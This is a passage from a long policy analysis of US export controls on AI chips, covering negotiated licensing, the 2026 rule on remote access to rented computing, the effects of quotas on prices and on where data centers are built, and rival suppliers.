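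The program doesn't replace licensing. Morgan Lewis notes that participants must comply with export controls and with policies on who may use the technology. A package for a Malaysian telephone company would therefore still need a license for its chips, even if a US agency had agreed to help finance it. A selected project could wait months for that license, like other applicants, unless BIS reviewed the buyer while other agencies reviewed the package.

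### Negotiated access or published rules

The best argument for negotiation is that it has already changed a buyer's behavior. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A fixed quota would have given G42 little reason to do so. Negotiators can also match security requirements to the project. A 1-gigawatt campus may justify resident inspectors, which would be excessive for a hospital with 40 GPUs.

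But a published rule could also have required G42 to remove Chinese equipment. Negotiation adds the freedom to ask different countries for different things, which is useful only if officials ask for the right things. Investment in Ohio does not stop a server from leaving a warehouse in Abu Dhabi, and it may weaken the security terms, because officials who have secured a large investment have a reason not to lose it over a failed inspection. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the March draft could help prevent diversion and secure the largest AI supercomputers. He also thought its worldwide reach suggested that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security.

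Negotiation favors governments with money or military importance, whether or not their data centers are safer. BIS justified the UAE's treatment partly by citing more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the country's help in operations against Iran. Few other governments could offer as much.

Companies also have trouble planning around decisions that depend on access to officials. In the CSIS survey, 85% of firms said they now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales. Several had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to find out where their applications stood, which smaller firms may not be able to afford. The US-China Business Council (2026) found that only 30% of companies in its survey thought BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. Its members want to sell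 to China, so they are not neutral, but a general dislike of export controls does not easily explain why they rated BIS lower than the other agencies.

Published rules have also been unpredictable and unfair. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's ceilings within four months, so a company that had planned around them would have been no better off than one waiting for a private deal. The rule also treated Poland and Germany differently without a convincing explanation.

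Under a better system, BIS would publish its security conditions, approve any operator that met them, and negotiate only over the few clusters large enough to matter strategically. Investment would be handled separately. The validated end user program and the UAE list, which other companies can apply to join, are a start. The next test is G42's deadline in April 2027. If BIS renews G42's permission and explains what the company had to do, companies elsewhere will know what to copy. Without that explanation, they will mainly conclude that approval depends on having a government with something to trade.

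## Renting computing power across zone borders

A Chinese company that can't get a license to buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in Malaysia instead. Its engineers upload their code and data, train the model on the rented chips, and download the result. Renting suits training well because a run lasts weeks, so a delay of a fraction of a second between Beijing and Johor makes no difference. If the data is too large to upload, people can carry it there. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

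A country quota doesn't solve this problem, because it counts chips by where they are installed. A cluster in Johor would count against Malaysia's quota even if every user were in Shanghai.

### How much Chinese companies rented

Nobody has published a reliable total for computing power rented across zone borders. BIS gave no figure when it released its November 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). But some known deals are large. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, at a data center in Indonesia. At roughly 40,000 TPP each, those GPUs total about 92 million TPP. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured most of a Japanese company's 15,000 Blackwell GPUs.

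Megaspeed, the Singapore operator already under investigation over diversion, is at the center of the American debate. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), the company built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $40,000 per GPU, that would buy 300,000 GPUs. This number is a poor measure of renting, though, because it is based on deals rather than deliveries and some of the chips may have gone to China.

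### Why export law missed renting

Congress wrote export control law mainly for items that move between countries, but a rented chip stays where it is. BIS treated software similarly. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency did not count it as an export when foreigners used a program on an American server, as long as they couldn't download the program or receive its code.

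BIS regulated chip rentals through an end-use control, which restricts a shipment because of what the recipient will do with the goods. Such controls already stop ordinary machine tools from going to missile factories. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, shipping chips requires a license if the recipient will rent them to certain customers. This approach let BIS avoid reversing its old opinions that renting out a chip is not an export.

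This approach needs no new law, but the license requirement covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the requirement, since those chips never leave the United States.

### What triggers a license

Section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. The headquarters test applies, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. Access through a reseller counts too. BIS reviews applications case by case.

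American cloud companies are exempt from the five-country license requirement but not from this one. Microsoft could receive servers in Johor without a license only while its Chinese customers there stayed below the limit.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across linked data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies connect many of their sites in roughly this way, so if BIS reads the definition broadly, such a company might have a single allowance of 12 million TPP for much of its worldwide network.

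Under US export rules, a supplier has "knowledge" if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, even without proof. Officials can infer that awareness when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out, so a server maker can't protect itself by never asking who the tenants are. Its liability depends on what it knows when it makes the sale, so an honest supplier isn't liable for a tenant who arrives a year later.

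If a data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The operator may therefore be liable for a tenant it takes on later.

**Recommender systems.** BIS exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. It says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The capacity must be used only for that purpose and must be reported, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because TikTok depends on recommending videos.

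### Two sites and four tenants

Suppose Hoshi Cloud, an invented Japanese operator, has 3,000 H100s in Osaka and 2,000 in Fukuoka. Japan is outside the five-country requirement, so only section 744.24 matters.

| Tenant | Ultimate parent | H100s in Osaka | H100s in Fukuoka | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Japan | 1,600 | 900 | 0 |
| Hospital group | Japan | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Film studio | Netherlands | 600 | 500 | 0 |
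| Game developer based in Singapore | China | 500 | 400 | 14.2 million |

Hoshi, the game developer, has 7.9 million TPP in Osaka and 6.3 million in Fukuoka. Neither site exceeds the limit if they run separately, but linking them would put Hoshi 2.2 million over.

Now Hoshi orders 1,000 more H100s for the carmaker. If the sites are linked and the supplier knows about the game developer, the supplier needs a license for the whole order. This is true even though the developer will never use the new chips, because the test applies to the data center that receives them. One Chinese tenant can therefore delay other tenants' deliveries, which gives operators a strong reason to turn Chinese tenants away.

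Hoshi could instead cut the developer to 759 H100s, the most that fit under 12 million TPP. It could also separate the two sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

Separation might not be enough if a Chinese bank also rented 300 H100s in Osaka. The bank and the game developer would each be well below the limit there, but together they would have 12.6 million TPP. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a limit on what a data center provides to "companies", so a cautious operator would add up the tenants' computing power.

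Hoshi could also break the rule without ordering or moving any chips. If a Chinese group bought the Dutch film studio, the studio's 1,100 H100s would start to count, and they alone total 17.4 million TPP.

### The February deadline

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. An operator that spent the first month working out who owned its tenants would have 60 days left, slightly less than the average wait for a license in 2025.

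Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", but BIS isn't threatening to disable the chips they already have. The penalty therefore matters most to operators that plan to grow, and much less to those that won't need more servers until their current ones wear out.

The rule also includes claims about whether earlier data center projects with Chinese users were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. Operators had some reason to feel safe, because BIS's May guidance had let them keep using even chips that arrived without a valid license (Hogan Lovells, 2026).

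### Earlier attempts and the bill in Congress

The AI Diffusion Rule relied on a certification covering rented infrastructure, which buyers had to sign and exporters had to file with BIS before shipping more than 253 million TPP, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That is about 16,000 H100s, or 21 times the limit in section 744.24. A false certification could have led to penalties only if BIS discovered it, and BIS would have received nothing in advance about smaller shipments.

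The AI Diffusion Rule was stricter in one respect because it controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. BIS removed that control in November. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips within the limit can now bring it to China without a license for the weights.

In January 2024, BIS also proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it didn't finish the rule before the administration changed a year later.

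The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate renting directly by adding remote access to the activities it can control under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then write rules without needing a shipment or transfer to regulate, so the rules could also cover chips in Virginia. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentions a bill, probably this one, that was still pending in the Senate in mid-November.

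The bill would also make the policy harder to abandon, which matters because the Commerce Department may not fully support it. Commerce admitted that others had written the November rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as a sign that the department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. BIS, which is part of Commerce, now decides how generously to grant the licenses.

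### How companies and governments reacted

Nvidia had begun limiting Chinese customers' access to rented chips before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. One reaction was that this would "definitely hurt business". *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) concludes that Chinese buyers were running short of both rented chips and cards they could legally buy.

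Nvidia's limit is far looser than the government's. If revenue is roughly proportional to the number of chips rented, a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 65 times what section 744.24 allows without a license. Morales reports that after BIS published the rule, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

Singapore and Malaysia have mostly responded to the five-country license requirement. The limit on renting could be just as costly for operators there that built data centers for Chinese tenants, since a license for the chips doesn't help much if those tenants can't use them.

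China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone, but didn't specify any, according to EconoTimes. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

### Can an operator know who uses its chips?

The company that runs a data center may be several contracts away from the people using it. It might lease a hall to a cloud company, which sells capacity to a reseller, which rents it to a startup in Singapore with an owner in Hangzhou. An internet address is weak evidence of where a user is, because anyone can route traffic through another country.

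BIS still expects data centers to find out who owns their customers. Wise (2026), of the law firm Crowell, had already advised companies in June to trace each customer's ownership to the ultimate owner, wherever the customer operates.

Tracing a tenant's owners can be legally difficult. The Affiliates Rule also depends on tracing owners, and the law firm Parker Poe (2026) warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may prohibit companies from collecting the information BIS wants for it. The firm also found no commercial screening tool that could add up stakes held by companies on different US lists. Section 744.24 depends on the location of headquarters and parents instead of a 50 percent total, so the arithmetic is easier, but a tenant can refuse to provide this information for the same legal reasons.

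The limit is high enough that operators can investigate each customer who reaches it. At an assumed $2 an hour per GPU, a customer renting 760 H100s pays about $13 million a year, and operators have few customers that large. Resellers are harder to investigate because a single reseller account may represent hundreds of users, some with the same hidden owner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires applicants sending chips to China under its January 2026 policy to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is there. The importer must also screen its customers, and Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that this requirement covers cloud companies that rent out the chips. If BIS also required large data centers elsewhere to list such users, officials could compare names across operators, which no single operator can do.

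### Splitting a tenant among providers

Ten unrelated providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each provider would be below the limit if it had no other Chinese customers. The company would have 7,000 H100s, or about 111 million TPP. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centers, but these would be linked only if the tenant connected them. Even if BIS decided that the tenant's connections counted, each provider might not know about the other nine.

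The split would make a single large training run harder, because chips in a cluster exchange results constantly and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Newer methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, reduce the problem by letting separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging updates only once every few hundred steps. But DiLoCo takes extra engineering, and a company would still have to manage ten contracts and ten sets of machines.

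Splitting work across sites is much less of a drawback for running finished models than for training them, because each site can answer its own users' questions independently. Small experiments are also easy to split. The rule will therefore probably do more to keep Chinese companies from renting large training clusters than to limit how much AI they run abroad.

### Training and ordinary business

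The limit is low enough to cover any cluster capable of training a model at the current frontier. It is less than the computing power of three Nvidia NVL72 racks with GB300-class GPUs. But it still allows substantial training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 759 H100s. This estimate excludes the many experiments that preceded the final run, and the model is now two years old.

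TPP measures speed, so the limit also doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. Renting 2,000 H100s for a week would trigger the rule, but renting 700 for a year would not, even though the year-long rental would get 18 times as much computing done.

The limit also doesn't distinguish training from other uses. Hoshi's game developer would count in full even if it used its 900 H100s only to draw scenery, while a Chinese laboratory could train a language model on 700 without its provider needing a license. BIS did this partly on purpose, because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. But a limit on computing power applies in the same way whether the customer is running an advanced model or a customer service chatbot.

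The recommender exemption depends on what the customer is doing, which makes it harder to check. ByteDance could rent thousands of GPUs to train TikTok's recommendation system and use the same GPUs to train a chatbot overnight. Cloud companies usually promise not to look inside their customers' work, and electricity use or network traffic might not reveal the difference, because both jobs can keep a large cluster busy for weeks. An operator that uses the exemption will mostly have to trust what its customer says, as it would have under the AI Diffusion Rule.

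## What zones do to prices and to where data centers are built

License requirements and quotas also affect what computing power costs. If buyers in one zone want more chips than the rules allow, the same chip becomes worth more there than elsewhere. Who can collect the difference depends largely on how the government allocates licenses and quotas.

### One chip in two zones

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 in Northland, where anyone may buy it. At that price, buyers in Southland would take 100,000 chips, and each $1,000 increase would reduce that number by 5,000. The US government gives Southland a quota of 50,000. (The countries and numbers are invented.)

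Southland's buyers bid against each other until the price reaches $40,000 and half the demand has dropped out. The gap is $10,000 a chip, or $500 million in total.

| Who collects it | How | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Charges $40,000 in Southland and $30,000 in Northland | Up to $500 million |
| Approved operator | Brings in chips outside the quota at $30,000 and rents them out at Southland rates | Up to $125 million for a single operator |
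| Licensing government | Auctions permits, charges a duty, or asks for investment in return for a license | Up to $500 million |
| Smuggler | Buys in Northland and sells in Southland | Up to $10,000 a chip, minus costs and risk |

If the seller keeps its price at $30,000 and officials approve orders first come, first served, the gain goes to the Southland buyers who get licenses. The buyers who dropped out lose about $250 million of benefit, which no one else gains.

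The operator's gain is smaller because its own imports shrink the price gap. If it imports 25,000 chips, the price falls to $35,000 and the operator gains $5,000 on each. If it imported 50,000, the gap would close and it would gain nothing. A lone approved operator therefore has a reason to keep Southland short of chips. In a standard model of competition, four operators would reduce the gap to about $2,000. A government that wants low prices in Southland should therefore approve several operators, even if one could meet all the demand.

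Renting across the border also limits the gap. Spread over four years of constant use, $10,000 comes to about 29 cents an hour. A Southland company that can rent chips in Northland won't pay much more than the Northland rate. The gap should last longest for work that must stay in Southland, such as processing hospital records that cannot legally leave the country.

### When a shortage comes first

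Now suppose chips are so scarce that the price in Northland rises to $42,000. Southland's buyers want only 40,000 chips at that price, so they don't fill their quota of 50,000. The quota therefore has no effect on prices or sales.

The real market moved in this direction in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that power for data centers was the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025, but that chip supply became the tightest limit in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Memory was also scarce, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper as they age.

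In such a market, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in Kuala Lumpur goes to a buyer in Texas. In March 2026, for example, uncertainty over licenses delayed H200 sales to China, and Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to newer chips for American customers, according to CNAS.

The Southland example assumes that the price rises until supply meets demand, but chipmakers often ration instead. TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, even if they pay less, and long contracts can make extra capacity unavailable to anyone else. A small operator in a quota country might get no chips even if it offered more than Amazon. Its country's quota would then go unused even though the operator wanted the chips.

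A shortage also mostly delays the point at which a cumulative quota limits purchases, rather than preventing the quota from ever limiting them. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales were growing very fast, though more slowly than demand, while the AI Diffusion Rule's country quota was fixed.

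### Lawful price differences

There is little public evidence of lawful price gaps between zones. Cloud companies charge different rates in different countries, but they did so before chip controls. Amazon has long charged over 50% more for an ordinary rented server in São Paulo than in Virginia, and import duties, taxes and electricity are more likely reasons than export rules. A higher price for GPUs in São Paulo would therefore be little evidence that zones affect prices unless the difference grew after November 2026.

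The clearest case is the US duty on chips for China. President Trump said in December 2025 that the US government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not for American use, which would cover H200s that pass through for testing on their way to China. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. If it applied in full to the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter, the government collected about $600 million. It isn't clear how much of that Nvidia absorbed and how much Chinese buyers paid.

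### Where the chips are

Researchers have measured the distribution of AI computing power by following shipments, listing large clusters, or working out who owns the chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 estimate based on shipments. The researchers used customs records to trace chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged, and then added the chips that China makes itself. They found that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives 78% for the first half of 2026. It also says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, which is higher than its share of computing power because its average chip is weaker.

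*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar result in its list of clusters, with about 75% of the recorded computing performance in the United States and 15% in China.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records and Chinese production | United States 72%, China about 10% (since 2022) | A server declared in Malaysia and then smuggled to China may count as Malaysian |
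| List of large clusters | United States about 75%, China 15% (2025) | Covers only 10–20% of world performance |
| Ownership | Five American companies 71% (end of 2025) | Doesn't show where the chips are |

China is the hardest country to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) used cluster data for its comparison and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total.

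The near match between the first and last rows is partly a coincidence. Amazon and Microsoft own many chips abroad, while companies outside the top five, such as xAI, own many in the United States.

Estimates for smaller countries are much less reliable, and governments may not have better ones. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials lacked proper records of who was buying AI chips there. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to supply the names.

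### Which countries would have filled their quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule's quota of 50,000 H100s per country was small next to the world's stock of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts that stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so one country's quota would be about 0.3% of it. A later report, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), implies an even smaller share. It finds that about 60 very large sites amount to 12 million H100s, or 27% of deployed AI computing power, which would make the world total about 44 million. That total is probably too high because some of those sites are still under construction.

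It is possible to work out how fast a country would have had to buy. Suppose its purchases under the quota grew 2.5-fold each year, in line with world sales:

First-year purchases × (1 + 2.5 + 6.25) = 790 million TPP

The first-year figure is about 81 million TPP, or 5,100 H100s. A country that started above that level in 2025 and kept pace would have filled its quota by the end of 2027. To fill it by the end of 2026, it would have needed to start with about 14,300 H100s.

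These numbers are modest, but chips for approved operators and small orders didn't count toward the quota. In many countries, American cloud companies build most of the data centers, so the quota would have mattered mainly where local companies or their foreign tenants had large plans of their own. The dates below are rough estimates on that basis.

| Country | Evidence | When the quota would probably have filled |
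|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 3.5 gigawatts of data centers projected by 2027, nearly half suited to AI chips | 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | One license each for up to 35,000 GB300s, or 2.1 billion TPP | November 2025 |
| India | About 3 gigawatts planned; a government program had lined up over 34,000 GPUs of various kinds by mid-2025 | 2025 or 2026 |
| Singapore | Nvidia shipments of up to $2.6 billion in fiscal 2025, but little spare electricity | 2026 |
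| Indonesia | The 2,300 GPUs that a Shanghai company arranged to use would take up 12% | 2027, if at all |
| Brazil | Very large projects, mostly unbuilt | 2027, if at all |

The projections for Malaysia and India come from CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which relies on data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, a full quota of GB300-class chips needs about 26 megawatts. Malaysia could have used up the quota with 1.5% of its expected AI capacity.

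The Gulf licenses would have exceeded the quota even if Washington had doubled it. G42 would have had to become a national validated end user. The ceiling for those users was still too low in November 2025 and would not have been high enough for all 35,000 chips until the second quarter of 2026.

In October 2025 Nscale, a British operator, announced plans to install 12,600 GB300s for Microsoft at Sines, on Portugal's Atlantic coast. They come to 756 million TPP, or 96% of Portugal's quota. If BIS had counted them against the quota, Portuguese buyers would have been left with room for about 570 more GPUs.

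### What has moved investment

Unlimited access to chips doesn't by itself attract data centers. Germany, Japan and France have never faced a quota and were once among the leaders in supercomputing. Epoch AI finds that they now have marginal shares of the performance in large AI clusters, which it attributes mainly to the dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

Power and land explain much of Malaysia's data center boom. In 2019, three years before the first chip controls, Singapore stopped approving new data centers when projections showed that they could use 12% of its electricity by 2030. The Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, had land and power, and it drew projects that Singapore could not take.

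Export controls on China probably added to the boom, though, by pushing Chinese demand into Malaysia. According to CSIS, ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18% of the projected national total. Chinese companies would have had less need to rent abroad if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips at home. The November 2026 rule may now push some of that demand out of Malaysia.

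The first effects came within days. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports a halt in deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that affected Dell, Supermicro and other server makers. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites Financial Times sources who said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. The halt shows that a rule can stop deliveries to honest buyers before BIS has refused any licenses, though a pause of a few weeks does not show that investors are leaving.

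The Gulf is probably the best evidence that licensing affects where data centers are built. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) contrasts the region's energy and capital with the slow grid connections, permits and local politics that hold back American projects. The Gulf states had energy and capital before 2025, but their buyers needed export licenses, which often took a long time. Large chip deliveries became possible only after the agreements of May 2025.

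Even there, the agreements may have allowed existing plans to proceed more than they prompted new ones. G42's data center company was already aiming for 5 gigawatts across the Middle East, the same size as the campus the two governments announced for Abu Dhabi. War has since complicated the comparison. Epoch AI warned in an April 2026 newsletter that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

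India's data center boom is hard to attribute to the end of the quotas. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub there in October 2025, five months after the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, but it could probably have built much of the hub under the rule as an approved operator. India then offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. The end of the quotas mattered more to Indian companies such as Reliance, which plans a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat and would have needed its own approval.

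Brazil has cheap power and, since September 2025, a government plan for tax relief on data center equipment. Its largest proposed site, a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City", is next to an idle 3-gigawatt substation with wind and hydropower nearby. CSIS expected the quota to undercut the project. Brazilian buyers now need licenses again, so if the project stalls in 2027, the cause could be a lack of licenses or a failure to raise the $90 billion it needs.

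### Why American cloud companies gain

Ownership-based exemptions let an American company bring chips to Malaysia while its local competitors wait. In an early analysis, SemiAnalysis expected the AI Diffusion Rule to have little effect on total chip shipments, but to shift chips to partner countries and to large American cloud companies operating abroad.

A local operator with an empty building then has to choose between waiting for a license and renting the building to an American company. Take a 50-megawatt hall in Johor with room for 25,000 GPUs. All of the figures here are assumptions:

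- As a landlord, the operator collects $130 per kilowatt a month, or $78 million a year.
- As a cloud company, it rents out the GPUs at $3 an hour and takes in up to $657 million a year. Electricity and the wear on $1 billion of servers reduce that to about $360 million.

If the operator borrowed $400 million at 8% to build the hall, a six-month wait would cost it $39 million in lost rent while it paid $16 million in interest. The wait would be well worth it if the license were certain and customers were ready to sign. But the operator doesn't know whether BIS will approve the license, and its lenders may not accept that risk. CSIS expected most such operators to lease to foreign cloud companies for this reason, which seems likely for those with heavy debts, though a state-backed company could afford to wait.

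An operator that becomes a landlord still earns money, and the country still gets construction work. But the larger and more skilled part of the business goes elsewhere, along with some control over who gets computing power and at what price. Customers may find it hard to switch providers later, because moving data and rebuilding software are expensive.

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that foreign governments support to further their national interests. Epoch AI estimates that these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of them, so the projects would often depend on the kind of local operator that now needs a license in Malaysia.

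The AI Diffusion Rule would have helped the largest American cloud companies more than smaller rivals. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have put more than 7% of its computing power in one quota country, which the rule prohibited. Microsoft or Google could have spent the same amount there and stayed well below the limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all American chipmakers, told BIS that the rule seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies.

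That overstates the intent, since BIS had a security reason for favoring operators it could inspect and punish. The effect could still have been close to what the association feared. The Carnegie Endowment supported sorting countries into groups but also wanted to drop the 7% limit. Its *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the limit added little security to the other conditions.

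### How much would sellers have lost?

The boldest forecast came from Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, who wrote in January 2025 that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. That can't be right if he meant sales, because more than 75% of AI data center capacity was in the United States and its partner countries, where the rule set no quotas. Even if every sale elsewhere had disappeared, sales would have fallen by less than a quarter.

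Customs data suggest a lower limit. If the United States received 72% of new computing power and China about 10%, everyone else, including Germany, Japan and the other partners, shared about 18%. Quotas would have applied to only part of that share. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold most of the blocked chips to other buyers, so its immediate loss in 2026 would probably have been close to zero.

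The semiconductor association argued more carefully, warning that companies would apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to keep competitors out, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's quota. The first concern is reasonable, but the second applies mainly to cloud companies without universal approval, because chips under that approval didn't count toward the quota. The association also pointed out that replacing a failed chip could use up quota without adding to the country's computing power.

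Its main worry was that, in the longer term, buyers who can't rely on American chips may look for others, even if those are worse, and that customers who leave during a shortage might not come back. This is the industry's strongest argument, but it depends on how good the alternatives are, and Chinese suppliers had few chips to spare in 2025.

Defenders answered that the quotas would limit very few buyers. The Carnegie Endowment said 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, since most data centers have far fewer, but it expected India to reach the limit quickly. It also wanted the license exemption cut from about 1,700 H100s a year to 300 at first, because researchers and small businesses rarely need more than that and shell companies could abuse the higher figure.

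Both sides have a point, since the quotas would have had little effect on Nvidia's revenue but a large effect on a few countries, especially those growing fastest. Demand in most countries was small in 2024, but that is weak evidence about demand in 2027.

The defenders also argued that security would benefit because the largest training clusters would have stayed in the United States and allied countries, where theft or seizure is less likely. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, also wants to keep the most advanced training at home and with close allies, but warns that heavy restriction could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. She would supply partners such as India and Brazil with somewhat less powerful computing.

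### Testing the predictions

Nobody can check the forecasts of lost sales or hoarded licenses, because BIS never enforced the quotas. For the same reason, Nvidia's growth since then does not show that the industry was wrong.

The fear that frontier computing would move abroad without quotas is easier to test. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that removing most controls would speed the move to countries with generous subsidies and lower wages. A year later, the American share of new computing power had risen, and the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. This is only a partial test, because the Gulf states still needed licenses throughout that year and a campus planned in 2025 may not receive most of its chips until 2027 or later.

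CSIS was wrong to think that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the AI Diffusion Rule. It also expected Australia to gain the most from projects that left Southeast Asia, because Australia had about 3 gigawatts of capacity planned, plenty of energy and experienced data center builders. The quotas never tested that prediction, but the November 2026 rule does, since it requires licenses for Malaysian buyers but not for Australian ones.

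The best test would compare chip imports in 2027 into Malaysia and Thailand with those into Australia and India. If imports fell only in Malaysia and Thailand, and electricity prices and taxes had not changed much, licensing would be the likely cause. But customs records would not show a change in who owns the chips. Malaysia might import as many as before, with American companies owning most of them. BIS will have some of the ownership data, because suppliers have to report what they sell to American companies' subsidiaries there.

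### Signs of fragmentation

The chip market can usefully be called "fragmented" when buyers in different zones get different chips, prices or suppliers, and companies begin to organize themselves around the borders. Each of these changes leaves evidence, though people who warn that chip controls will fragment the market often don't say what they expect to see.

| Sign | How far it had appeared by December 2026 |
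|---|---|
| Chips designed for one zone | Clearly, in China: Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 |
| Different lawful prices for the same chip | In China, through the 25% tariff; little evidence elsewhere |
| Different leading suppliers | In China, where domestic chips have a growing role; hardly at all elsewhere |
| Data centers that follow license rules | Partly, in Malaysia and the Gulf |
| Companies that split sites or change owners to fit the rules | Starting |

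On this evidence, the world has one large market for AI chips and a separate Chinese one, with some strain in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. The quotas might have created a third group of countries with its own prices, but the chip shortage would have hidden much of the price difference in 2026.

The last sign may spread fastest, because it needs no new factories. Lawyers are already advising cloud companies to consider keeping Chinese customers on separate machines, and G42 has until April to become an American company. If that works, other operators in the Gulf and Southeast Asia will have a reason to look for American owners too.

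## Rival suppliers and chips outside the system

A company that can't get a license for Nvidia's chips could buy another supplier's. The US government can attach conditions to American chips only while most buyers would rather accept the conditions than switch.

### When a buyer would switch

A buyer that can get a license should accept its terms as long as:

US chip price + license cost < (rival chip price + switching cost) ÷ q

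Here q is the amount of useful work one rival chip does, as a fraction of what one US chip does. The license cost includes delay, compliance and any investment the US government asks for. The switching cost includes new software and the extra electricity and space that weaker chips need.

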